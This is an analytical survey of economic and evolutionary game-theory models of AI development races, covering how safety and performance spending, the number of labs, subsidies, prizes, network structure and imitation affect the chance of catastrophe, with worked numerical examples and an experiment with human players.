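The table shows, for three values of θ, what happens if computing power becomes 90 percent cheaper, with *A* adjusted so that each case starts from the same risk.

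| θ | Chance of disaster at the original price | At a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 32% |
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 48% |

The direction changes at θ = α/β, which is 1 here. If a lab doubles both kinds of spending, its safety level is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so safety rises when θ is below α/β and falls when θ is above it. In the second case, performance creates problems faster than safety work solves them, and a higher price for computing power makes everyone safer by slowing this down.

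The introduction to Jensen and colleagues' paper reverses this condition, but their formal claim and algebra match the table. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a web tutorial on the same model, also gives the rule as θ > α/β. Jensen and colleagues haven't proved the rule in general, but they tested it at many combinations of inputs and call such claims robust observations about the model.

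Whether a tax on computing power would make AI safer therefore depends on a number nobody has measured. Jensen and colleagues cite good evidence that performance follows a power law in computing power, but much less evidence on how safety scales. An advantage of the rule is that it does not require labs to differ.

### When safety gets cheaper

Suppose a research breakthrough doubles *A* in the example with θ = 1. If the labs kept their spending the same, the chance of disaster would fall from 44 to 27 percent. But each lab gives up some of the added safety to compete harder, which is called risk compensation. Spending on performance rises by about half, spending on safety falls by 14 percent, and the risk falls only to 33 percent.

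Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built a web app called SPT Model for exploring the problem. The app uses a related model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and others, in which competition can completely cancel out a safety breakthrough.

A stripped-down race shows how. Let each lab choose its performance *p* at no cost, and let it avoid a disaster with probability e^(−*p*/*k*), where *k* measures the quality of its safety techniques. Each lab again wins with probability *q*, its share of total performance, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If a lab raises its performance by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by (1 − *q*) percent and everyone's chance of survival falls by *p*/*k* percent. It therefore keeps going until

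*p*/*k* = 1 − *q*

With two identical labs, *q* is ½ and each lab chooses *p* = *k*/2. The probability of avoiding a disaster is e^(−1), or 37 percent, whatever *k* is. If safety techniques become twice as good, both labs double their performance and the risk of disaster stays at 63 percent.

(The solver's method is easy to follow here. With *k* = 1 and a starting guess of 0.1 for both labs, the successive best responses are 0.27, 0.40, 0.46 and 0.49, approaching 0.5.)

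Labs in this race fully offset safety improvements because danger is the only thing holding them back. In Jensen and colleagues' model, performance also costs money, so labs offset only part of the improvement. The web app also makes extra performance prohibitively expensive beyond a certain level. If no lab in the stripped-down race could go above *p* = 1, better safety techniques would not reduce the chance of disaster until *k* reached 2. At *k* = 4, both labs would be at the limit and the chance of disaster would be down to 39 percent. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may help most when labs are already as reckless as they can be.

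A safety breakthrough can raise the total risk. Suppose each of two labs is either careful, with no risk, or fast, with an independent 60 percent chance of disaster. A fast lab always beats a careful one, and labs moving at the same speed have equal odds. If both are careful, each wins half the time. A lab that goes fast alone wins only if it avoids disaster, which happens 40 percent of the time, so neither lab wants to switch. If a breakthrough cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 40 percent, going fast alone wins 60 percent of the time. Both labs then go fast, and the chance of at least one disaster rises from 0 to 64 percent.

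In that example, labs face an all-or-nothing choice and start out careful. Modeling Cooperation finds a similar reversal in its model but considers it highly unlikely in practice, because it requires both an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding the winner. Partial compensation seems a better default assumption. It also occurs with identical labs, so a modeller can study it without knowing much about any of them.

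### Which lab to subsidise

Subsidies are different because a government that subsidises one lab has to choose which one. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single lab makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, provided labs lose something in a disaster. The rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured lab can focus on safety. But this assumes that labs want performance only to win. If a more capable system is valuable in itself, the favoured lab may keep working on performance.

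With smaller subsidies, the best choice depends on how the labs differ. Suppose one lab is better at producing performance and any lab can cause a disaster. When θ is low, it is safer to subsidise the weaker lab, because subsidising the stronger one would widen the gap and push the weaker lab to take less care over safety. When θ is higher, it is safer to subsidise the stronger lab, which can then be more careful. At the highest values of θ in the example, no subsidy is best.

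Jensen and colleagues show that whether a government should favour a safety-conscious lab depends on what "safety-conscious" means. If the lab believes safety is hard to achieve (a low *A*), the government should favour it when the labs' beliefs are far enough apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the lab instead thinks it would lose more in a disaster (a high *d*), it is often better to subsidise the *less* concerned lab, because that lab cuts more corners when it falls behind, while the concerned lab holds back from doing so even without help.

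A model with identical labs yields none of this advice, but separate labs require more inputs. Each lab has seven (*A*, *B*, α, β, θ, *d* and *r*), so modelling nine different labs takes 63 numbers instead of the seven needed for nine identical ones.

### More firms, more risk?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects the race. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

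They also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. In an invented example, AGI is worth 10 to the winner, doom is a loss of 10 for every firm, and the chance of doom is 20 percent. With *n* equal firms, each expects 0.8 × 10/*n* − 0.2 × 10, which is 2 with two firms, 0 with four and −0.4 with five. If the fifth firm drops out while the others continue, it still faces the risk of doom but can't win the prize. It then expects −2, so it races. This example holds the chance of doom fixed, but in the Chicago model it rises with the number of firms, which lowers expected payoffs further. Tan's suicide region arises in a similar way.

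The critical number of firms also determines whether limiting their inputs raises or lowers the risk of doom. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but according to UChicago Harris (2026), the Chicago economists' policy school, it can improve safety when there are few firms, because they spend some of the resources on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms and reduce it in one with many. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

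The economists also see a case for a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. It would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious. Unlike the effect of the number of firms, this result depends on a difference between players, because a public project has different aims from its rivals.

Competition can also make firms too slow to deploy. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that may rush to deploy first or wait to learn from a rival's deployment. Rushing is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Waiting makes sense only if the first failure is survivable, which may explain why this result differs from those of models in which failure means extinction.

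### Prizes and shared hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the reasons labs race. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts a constant share of its computing power into making AI more capable and 5 percent into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its business and one wins an extra prize for commercial leadership. The earlier a lab finishes, the more likely it is to win that prize.

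Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also means living longer with dangerous systems. In Gan's baseline, the extra safety knowledge matters more. The model's main result concerns how much safety a lab must gain before it accepts one more month of delay. Measured as a reduction in total hazard (roughly, the probability of catastrophe when that is small), the requirement is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

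where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could win. If one rule binds all labs, the requirement is only *r*.

The term *Nr* appears because a lab that delays alone removes only 1/*N* of the danger that a joint delay would remove, yet its own payoff is postponed just as much. The other term appears because a lab that finishes early takes chances of winning the prize from its rivals, while the industry as a whole gains nothing. With three labs, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the requirement is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent, or 33 times the requirement under a common rule.

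| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures for three racing labs are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that labs would put half their computing power into research. So the model isn't independent evidence that three labs would race this hard, but it can show what would have to be true if they did. Discounting and shared danger are too weak to explain such a race, so the prize must account for most of it.

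Even that conclusion depends on the order in which the incentives are changed. Removing the prize's reward for speed first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after labs start counting all of the danger they add closes only 39 percent. The average across the two orders is 65 percent, which drops to 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the assumed race an equilibrium.

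Gan's labs are identical, and the formula uses only their number. That number affects the result in two ways. In the table, each lab's share of the danger shrinks as labs are added, so the total changes only if labs change their behavior. If each new lab brings a full share of danger, the requirement rises from 7.5 percent with two labs to 8.25 with three, then falls to 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the labs could win. Individual labs may then slow down as the industry grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated because more labs can cause a catastrophe.

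The same distinction applies to Jensen and colleagues' model. In the example with θ = 1, adding a third identical lab raises the chance of disaster from 44 to 63 percent. If all three labs were as careful as the original two had been, the chance would be 58 percent. About 14 of the 19 percentage points therefore come from having another lab that can fail, which a modeller could calculate without game theory, and only 5 come from tougher competition.

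### Restraint by one lab

The Chicago economists and Gan disagree about what happens if one lab holds back. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to being cautious, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may benefit. In Gan's model, if one of *N* similar labs slows down a little, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times a lab's ordinary business, and they speed up if it is worth less. With three labs the threshold is 3, exactly the value Gan assumes.

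A larger cut slows the rival labs in Gan's model somewhat. When one lab reduces its research share from 50 to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That fall is about a quarter of the one produced when the same limit binds all three labs.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and board committees, but it sets no limit on speed. In the model, if the accord led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would also race harder, raising the share used for research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule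 on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

Labs in Gan's model would also slow to the coordinated pace if they published every capability finding immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance everyone's systems, so each would take all of the added danger into account. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

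These labs choose one speed and keep it throughout the takeoff period. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change speed at any time, with a risk of disaster whenever the leading system is ahead of what safety research can handle. In an equilibrium it describes, equally advanced firms both pause while the gap between the leading system and safety research is small, but race once it is large. This may be because the danger rises more and more slowly as the gap grows, so a firm that is already far ahead of safety research adds little danger by continuing. Even identical firms can therefore switch from pausing to racing, and a modeller who knows only their average speed wouldn't predict the switch.

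### Counting labs and describing them

The stripped-down race makes it possible to separate the value of counting labs from the value of describing them. Each lab sets *p*/*k* equal to 1 − *q*. The winning chances of *n* labs add up to 1, so the total danger is always *n* − 1, and the chance of disaster is

1 − e^(−(*n* − 1))

This is 63 percent for two labs and 86 percent for three. It holds even if some labs have much better safety techniques than others. If one of two labs makes its techniques four times as good, its own danger (*p*/*k*) falls from 0.5 to 0.33. But its rival is now less likely to win and races harder, so the rival's danger rises from 0.5 to 0.67. A modeller who wants only the total risk needs the number of labs and nothing else. (Merging all the labs into one gives a risk of zero, because a single lab can win with almost no performance.)

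Labs may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Suppose that in a disaster one lab loses only the prize, while the other loses the prize plus an equal amount. If their techniques are equally good, the chance of disaster is 39 percent, the same as for two average labs. The result changes if their techniques also differ in quality.

| Safety techniques | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Equally good at both labs | 39% |
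| Four times as good at the unconcerned lab | 24% |
| Four times as good at the concerned lab | 51% |

The unconcerned lab takes the most risks, so better techniques do more good there. The modeller needs to know each lab's level of concern and quality of techniques, because the averages across labs would not distinguish these cases.

The exact cancellations in this toy model depend on convenient formulas, but the model suggests an order for adding detail. A modeller can first find how the number of identical labs affects the result, then let the labs differ in one trait, and then let two traits vary together. If the answer changes only at the last step, the modeller knows which facts about real labs are worth collecting.

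### Does a lab have a utility?

All of these models assume that a lab ranks outcomes consistently and keeps the same ranking for the whole race. Factions can make the ranking inconsistent, as in the earlier example of a lab whose commercial, safety and legal teams produce a circular ranking when they vote. A new chief executive, a large investor or the departure of a safety team could change the ranking during the race.

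Utilities are easiest to defend when only money is at stake. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models an AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Each player's utility is its profit, which an accountant could in principle check. The firms generally spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits, while the provider may spend too little because the firms keep part of the benefit. But the model covers problems like bad advice and toxic language and explicitly leaves out catastrophes, and no financial records show what a lab would lose in a catastrophe for humanity.

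In Gan's model, an observer can infer the product of κ and π from how hard the labs race, but not either value separately, because a large prize that depends weakly on speed produces the same race as a smaller prize that depends strongly on it. The difference matters for policy because the size of the prize determines whether rivals slow down or speed up when one lab holds back.

Modellers can reply that a lab only has to act roughly as though it were weighing those costs and benefits. The utility doesn't have to describe what anyone there feels. Modeling Cooperation compares the choice between safety and performance to an investor's choice between risk and return, and thinks it reasonable to expect companies to consider a similar trade-off. UChicago Harris offers a more specific defence. Some leaders of AI companies warn about catastrophe while investing billions in building the technology.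 A firm with a single, stable payoff could do both, even though the combination looks like a sign of confused goals. It would race because its rivals do, and it would support rules that bind everyone because they would relieve the pressure to race.

This defence shows only that the behaviour is compatible with a stable utility, not that labs have one. It would also fit a company whose leaders disagree, or one that sees warnings as good publicity. A better test would be whether labs that ask for common rules still support a concrete proposal that would bind both them and their rivals.

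The same ambiguity applies to the earlier example of several labs weakening their pledges to pause. The labs' values may have changed, or the same values may have led to a different choice as competitors caught up. Modellers usually prefer the second explanation because it lets them keep the utility fixed and change only the circumstances. If that explanation is right, a lab should become more cautious again when it has a comfortable lead.

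Modellers can also look for results that don't depend on the uncertain parts of the utility. Jensen and colleagues' rule about θ and α/β holds however bad a disaster would be for the labs, so modellers can use it without estimating how bad it would be. The rule still requires that labs want to win. Jensen and colleagues note that a lab that cared only about safety wouldn't face the same pressures.

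A fixed utility is most misleading when a policy is meant to change how a lab makes decisions. If the White House accord's independent board committees had real power, they could give more weight to safety whenever a lab chooses its speed. In Gan's model the labs' goals are the same before and after the accord, so the committees can only affect how much a lab spends on safety or how productive that spending is. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well such oversight works. To represent a committee that can overrule the chief executive, a modeller would have to split the lab into at least two agents and give each its own utility.

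## The same AI race in a uniform population and on a network

In most models in the previous section, each lab understands the game and picks the best reply to its rivals. Evolutionary game theory drops that assumption. Agents follow simple strategies and copy those that earn more, so those strategies spread. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race of this kind in a *well-mixed population*, where every agent is equally likely to race against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) keeps the game and the copying but places the agents on a network. Comparing the two is close to a controlled test of whether one kind of detail, the pattern of connections between labs, changes the results of an AI race model.

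### A race between labs that copy each other

Two labs race to complete *W* rounds of development, and in each round a lab plays either SAFE or UNSAFE. A safe lab pays a cost *c* for its precautions, while an unsafe lab avoids this cost and works *s* times as fast. In each round the labs share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie.

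In each round, an unsafe lab has a probability *f* of being exposed, and if it is, its products earn nothing in that round. A lab that never takes precautions also has a probability *p*ᵣ of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned but doesn't hurt its rival.

Both studies mostly use *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. In a short race of 100 rounds the prize is worth 100 per round, so the market benefit and the cost of safety hardly matter. If *f* and *p*ᵣ are both 0.5 and each lab keeps the same strategy throughout, the average payoffs per round are:

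| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe lab | 51 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe lab | 75.6 | 38.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like RAND's game when the harm from accelerating is small.

The labs don't work this out. From time to time one of them compares its payoff with another lab's and copies that lab's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference))

where the difference is how much more the other lab earns, and β, the intensity of selection, measures how strongly labs respond to it. At β = 0 the lab tosses a coin. Suppose half the labs are safe. Safe labs then average 26.4 and unsafe labs 56.9, so at β = 0.1, the value in most of Han and colleagues' results, a safe lab that looks at an unsafe one copies it about 95 percent of the time.

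*Racing to the precipice* does not show how teams adapt their strategies over time, so Han, Pereira and Lenaerts model this adaptation in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* to see which behaviour emerges. They start with two-lab races because these are simpler, and because a race with many teams may end with only the strongest two.

### When unsafe play spreads against everyone's interest

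Han and colleagues ask whether the labs would earn more if they were all safe, and whether safety would spread. For a short race, counting only the prize is enough to answer both questions.

Two safe labs each earn *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe labs finish *s* times sooner, so each earns *sB*/2*W*, multiplied by the probability 1 − *p*ᵣ of avoiding a disaster. All labs therefore do better under safety if

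*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*

To find out which strategy spreads, suppose that new strategies appear very rarely. Almost all the time, the population is then entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and what matters is whether one safe lab is more likely to take over an unsafe population than the reverse. In a large population, that is true when safe labs earn more in an even mix of the two. (Game theorists say that safety is then *risk-dominant*.) A safe lab wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe lab wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, and wins it *s* times sooner. Safety therefore spreads if

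½ > (1 − *p*ᵣ) × (*s* + ½*s*)

which simplifies to *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds for the probability of disaster are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe play spreads and the labs are better off. Above 0.78, safe play spreads without regulation. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where every lab would earn more if all were safe but unsafe play still spreads. They recommend regulation only in this zone, since forcing labs to be safe when the probability is below 0.33 would reduce what they earn.

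The dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma up to a probability of about 0.67 and a coordination game from there to 0.78. In the coordination game, a lab does best to stay safe if its rival is safe, but the worse equilibrium is easier to reach. A lab that plans ahead might need only a credible assurance about its rival in this range, but such an assurance would not influence labs that copy each other.

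The lower threshold depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe labs finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, so their prize counts for 50 percent more. That is reasonable if a lab can go straight into another race. If the prize comes only once and the labs lose nothing by waiting, any risk of disaster makes universal safety better for them, and the dilemma zone runs from 0 to 0.67.

The model also assumes that only the labs' own earnings count. Han and colleagues also tried disasters that destroy some or all of a safe rival's earnings, and the thresholds for the short race did not change. This is weak reassurance, because a safe lab that is losing to an unsafe one earns almost nothing that a disaster could destroy (1.8 per round in the table). The model leaves out the public's losses, so the recommendation to leave low-risk races alone does not apply to a disaster that kills bystanders.

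Adding labs that react to their rivals does not change the outcome of the short race. Han and colleagues included a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. Against an unsafe rival, a lab using this strategy is half a step behind by the time it reacts and stays behind to the finish, so it loses the whole prize. In RAND's repeated game, by contrast, reacting one round late was usually good enough.

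More competitors make the dilemma worse. When *N* labs race for one prize, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/*s* and the upper one becomes

1 − 1/(*s* × *N* × (1 + ½ + … + 1/*N*))

which is 0.94 for five labs and 0.97 for nine. A single unsafe lab is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

### Long races reverse the dilemma

If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and labs live off the market. With *f* = 0.6, the payoffs per round are:

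| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe lab | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Unsafe lab, *p*ᵣ = 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Unsafe lab, *p*ᵣ = 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

A safe lab now earns more against either kind of rival, largely because it gets the whole market whenever an unsafe rival is exposed. Safety spreads. But when *p*ᵣ is 0.1, two unsafe labs would earn 1.16 each, compared with 1.00 for two safe ones, because neither pays for precautions. Universal safety is better for the labs only if

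*p*ᵣ > 1 − (*b* − 2*c*) / (*b*(1 − *f*²))

which is 0.22 here. (Cimpeanu and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round, though their description of it is right.) Below that level, Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking. In an article for The Conversation, members of the group call the two kinds of race sprints and marathons, and argue that governments should regulate sprints first.

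The case for encouraging risk is weaker than the case for restraining it. At *p*ᵣ = 0.1, labs earn about 13 percent less if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe, and that figure again excludes any harm a disaster might do outside the industry.

### Adding the network

Cimpeanu and colleagues object that real firms are not equally connected. Some compete in more markets than others, and some have far more influence on their competitors. In their version, each link between two agents is a separate two-lab race. An agent can copy only the agents it is linked to, and its score is the sum of its payoffs from its races.

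| Population | Agents | Links per agent | Length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 100 | 99 | 1,000 generations |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4 | 1,000 generations |
| Scale-free network | 1,000 | 4 on average | 10,000 generations |

One generation gives as many opportunities to copy as there are agents. The lattice is a grid of 32 by 32 agents whose edges wrap around. The scale-free networks are of two kinds. In the first, new agents are more likely to link to well-connected ones, as in the epidemic study, and the biggest hubs have dozens of links. In the second, each new agent picks existing links at random and connects to the agents at both ends. This also produces hubs, but with many triangles, in which two neighbours of an agent are also neighbours of each other.

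Each agent starts with a randomly assigned strategy, safe or unsafe, and follows it throughout each race until it copies another agent. The researchers left out strategies that react to a rival, to make the network's effect easier to see. They used an average of four links per agent to match the lattice, and set β to 1, which they say is consistent with laboratory experiments. They generated ten networks of each scale-free kind and ran each setting 25 times on every network, so that one unusual network or starting assignment would not determine the result.

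The network version takes much more computation than the well-mixed version. A map of the short race covering every listed speed and disaster probability has 357 points. At 250 runs per point, that takes 89,250 runs for one kind of network, and each run includes ten million opportunities to copy. For the well-mixed population, the two formulas above give the boundaries of the same map immediately.

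The comparison is also slightly imperfect because the populations differ in size and the runs differ in length. Some networks take longer to settle, and the researchers wanted to save computing time. The fairest comparison is between the lattice and the scale-free networks, which have nearly the same number of agents and the same average number of links.

### What the network changed

The lattice made almost no difference. A little safe play appeared near the top of the short race's dilemma zone, where the well-mixed population had none, and letting agents race against their diagonal neighbours too gave much the same picture. (The epidemic comparison found the opposite pattern, with a large effect from the lattice and a small one from the scale-free network.)

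Scale-free networks reduced unsafe play in most of the short race's dilemma zone, and those with many triangles reduced it further. The improvement was greatest when disaster was fairly likely. Unsafe play still took over near the lower end of the zone, so Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that a short race on such a network needs less regulation, but still some.

In the long race, scale-free networks could instead make unsafe play more common. With *f* = 0.6, this happened in settings where the labs gain from unsafe play, which the researchers count as an improvement, but also at some disaster probabilities above 0.22, where universal safety would have been better. One caption in the paper describes a significant reduction in unsafe play for almost all settings in both kinds of race, which fits the short race better than the long one.

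Hubs probably produce these results because their payoffs depend on neighbours who copy them. In the short race with *p*ᵣ = 0.5, an unsafe hub with 40 safe neighbours earns 40 × 75.6 = 3,024, far more than a neighbour with four links could, so the neighbours copy it. Once they are unsafe too, the hub's payoff falls to 40 × 38.3, or about 1,530. A safe hub whose neighbours have copied it earns 40 × 51 = 2,040, so an agent linked to both hubs will tend to copy the safe one. In a well-mixed population, no agent has its own group of neighbours to copy it. All agents meet the same mixture of rivals, and the unsafe ones always earn more.

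The same reasoning explains why networks increase unsafe play in a long race when *p*ᵣ is 0.1, since a hub with unsafe followers then earns 1.16 per link instead of 1.00. It does not explain the extra unsafe play when *p*ᵣ is above 0.22. That may happen because a hub's many links raise its total payoff more than its worse strategy lowers it. At *p*ᵣ = 0.3, an unsafe hub with 40 unsafe neighbours earns about 36, while a safe agent with four links earns at most 8, so agents with few links may keep copying the hub.

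### Agents that are always safe

If hubs matter so much, a regulator might need to control only a few of them. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by making some agents permanently safe, whatever they or their neighbours earned. They chose these agents in order of how many links they had, starting with the most connected.

In a short race with *p*ᵣ = 0.5, safety rose sharply as the hubs became permanently safe, rose less as the best-connected of the remaining agents followed, and then levelled off. The sharp early rise did not occur when the researchers made the same top 10 percent of agents safe but left the biggest hubs until last. In a short race with *p*ᵣ = 0.1, where unsafe play earns the labs more, the original intervention reduced unsafe play only gradually. Starting with the hubs is therefore attractive to a regulator who doesn't know how dangerous the technology is, because it does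 a lot of good if the danger is high and little harm if the danger is low.

Permanently safe agents had very little effect in the well-mixed population, even when they made up 10 percent of it. The two versions therefore predict different effects for a rule that binds only the leading developer, like the one in the introduction. In the well-mixed version the other labs carry on as before, while on a scale-free network many of them copy the leader.

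In the long race, a single permanently safe agent placed in the largest hub usually turned the entire population of 1,000 safe. This happened at *p*ᵣ = 0.3, where an all-safe population is better for the labs, and also at 0.1, where it is worse for them.

In these long races, a safe lab earns more than an unsafe one against any given rival, and safety spreads unaided in a well-mixed population. The network had made unsafe play common, and the permanently safe hub only restored the result from the uniform population, which each lab's own payoffs already favoured. In the short race at *p*ᵣ = 0.5, those payoffs favour unsafe play, and the researchers had to convert more than one hub.

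The copying rule also qualifies the result. Because agents can only copy a neighbour's strategy, a population that becomes entirely safe stays safe. One permanently safe agent keeps the population from ever becoming entirely unsafe, so on any connected network chance alone would eventually make everyone safe, though this might take far longer than any simulation could run. The result would be more convincing if agents sometimes tried unsafe play without copying a neighbour.

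The researchers made a tenth of the hubs permanently safe and then either sped them up or raised their payoffs by 10 million, so that every neighbour who looked at them would copy them. The extra speed or payoff improved safety in the short race only slightly. Having enough safe hubs apparently mattered more than how successful each one was.

### One prize or many

The network's effect depends on adding up each agent's payoffs across its links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each agent's total by its number of links, the scale-free networks behaved much like the well-mixed population. In one part of the long race, where safety would have been better, these networks produced more unsafe play than the well-mixed population.

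Adding payoffs across races, rather than averaging them, can reverse which lab copies the other. Suppose a permanently safe hub has 40 rivals in a short race with *p*ᵣ = 0.5, and only three of them are safe. It loses 37 races and ties three, for a total of 3 × 51 + 37 × 1.8, or about 220. One of its unsafe rivals has four links, beats the hub and ties with three other unsafe labs, for a total of 75.6 + 3 × 38.3, or about 190. Because the hub's total is larger, the rival copies it and becomes safe. Per race, the hub earns 5.5 and the rival 47.6, so the copying would go the other way if they compared averages.

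The right rule depends on what the links represent. The Conversation article points out that there are hundreds of AI races, towards goals as different as marketing tools and military hardware. Adding makes sense for a company that competes in 40 markets, because it can win 40 prizes and smaller firms may well look up to it for its total profits. Dividing makes sense if each extra market brings extra costs, which is roughly how the researchers interpret it.

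Neither rule fits a race to build AGI first, because there is only one prize however many rivals a lab has. The closest match is Han and colleagues' race with *N* labs, in which extra competitors widen the dilemma zone and make safety harder to sustain. On a scale-free network, by contrast, having many rivals makes a lab a hub and tends to promote safety in a short race. The network result is therefore better evidence about ordinary competition between AI products than about the AGI race, which worries people most.

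*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races. Open and proprietary AI models already coexist, with different prices and specialities. If that continues, a lab that comes second in a market still earns something, and a safe lab's payoff against an unsafe rival should be higher than 1.8.

### Nine labs instead of a thousand

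The smallest of these populations has 100 agents, but there are only about nine frontier developers. A lab in a network of nine can have at most eight links, so it cannot be a hub in the same sense.

In the calculation above, a safe hub with 40 rivals needed three of them to be safe before an unsafe neighbour with four links would copy it. A hub with eight rivals would need four, so the share of rivals that must already be safe rises from 7.5 percent to half. A group as small as one agent in a thousand also has no equivalent among nine labs, where a single lab is a ninth of the population.

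Chance also matters more in a small group. If the safest of nine labs goes bankrupt or changes strategy, there may be no safe lab left for the others to copy. The formulas for the well-mixed population also leave out this effect, because they compare the two strategies in the limit of a large population.

### Copying and planning

Labs that plan would respond differently to the network. In the short race with *p*ᵣ = 0.5, unsafe play earns more against both safe and unsafe rivals, so a lab that chose its best reply would be unsafe in all its races, whether it had two links or 200. With *s* = 1.5, this holds for disaster probabilities up to about 0.66, which covers most of the dilemma zone. Over that range, the network promotes safety only because labs copy whoever earns the highest total, without considering why that total is high.

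Neither study models more far-sighted labs, which might stay safe because they expect others to follow their example. That could make hubs important again, but for a different reason.

Real labs probably copy each other to some extent. When nobody knows what works, imitating a successful competitor is sensible, and it takes far less information than calculating an equilibrium. But in a run on a scale-free network, each agent gets about 10,000 opportunities to copy after seeing how whole races turned out, while a frontier lab may see the end of a race to AGI only once. Copying is a more defensible assumption for repeated contests, such as successive releases of coding assistants.

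Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played a similar game in pairs as rival companies. Safe development moved a player one step forward and unsafe development one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front won 100 points, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the player had spent on unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

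Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants were no less reckless when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Further analysis found that participants tended to respond to their opponent. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant would play unsafe next were nearly twice as high after an unsafe move by the opponent. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. The researchers stress that these later findings were exploratory and do not prove cause and effect.

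If labs react to each other during a race, the network study left out something important, because its agents never do. Reacting made no difference to the short race in Han and colleagues' well-mixed version, but this result may not carry over to hubs. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that reactive strategies could remove the harm that permanently safe agents do to innovation in long races.

The experiment also suggests that people respond to payoffs less sharply than the simulated labs do. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model to the choices, and the best fit had β = 0.01 with a 5 percent chance of trying a strategy at random. The network study used β = 1 and no random trials. The two values of β can be roughly compared because the prize is 100 in the experiment and 100 per round in the short race. With β = 0.01, a lab that earns 30 less than its neighbour copies it 57 percent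 of the time, and with β = 1 it almost always does.

Hubs in the short race would probably keep their influence, because a lead of 1,000 points is decisive even at β = 0.01. Their influence looks more fragile in the long race, where a safe hub with 40 safe neighbours earns about 36 points more than a small unsafe agent. At β = 0.01, that lead gives the hub only a 59 percent chance of being copied. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* also notes that the benefit of adding unconditionally cooperative agents depends on the intensity of selection. Cimpeanu and colleagues expected a much lower β to help permanently safe agents in the well-mixed population, where they had made almost no difference.

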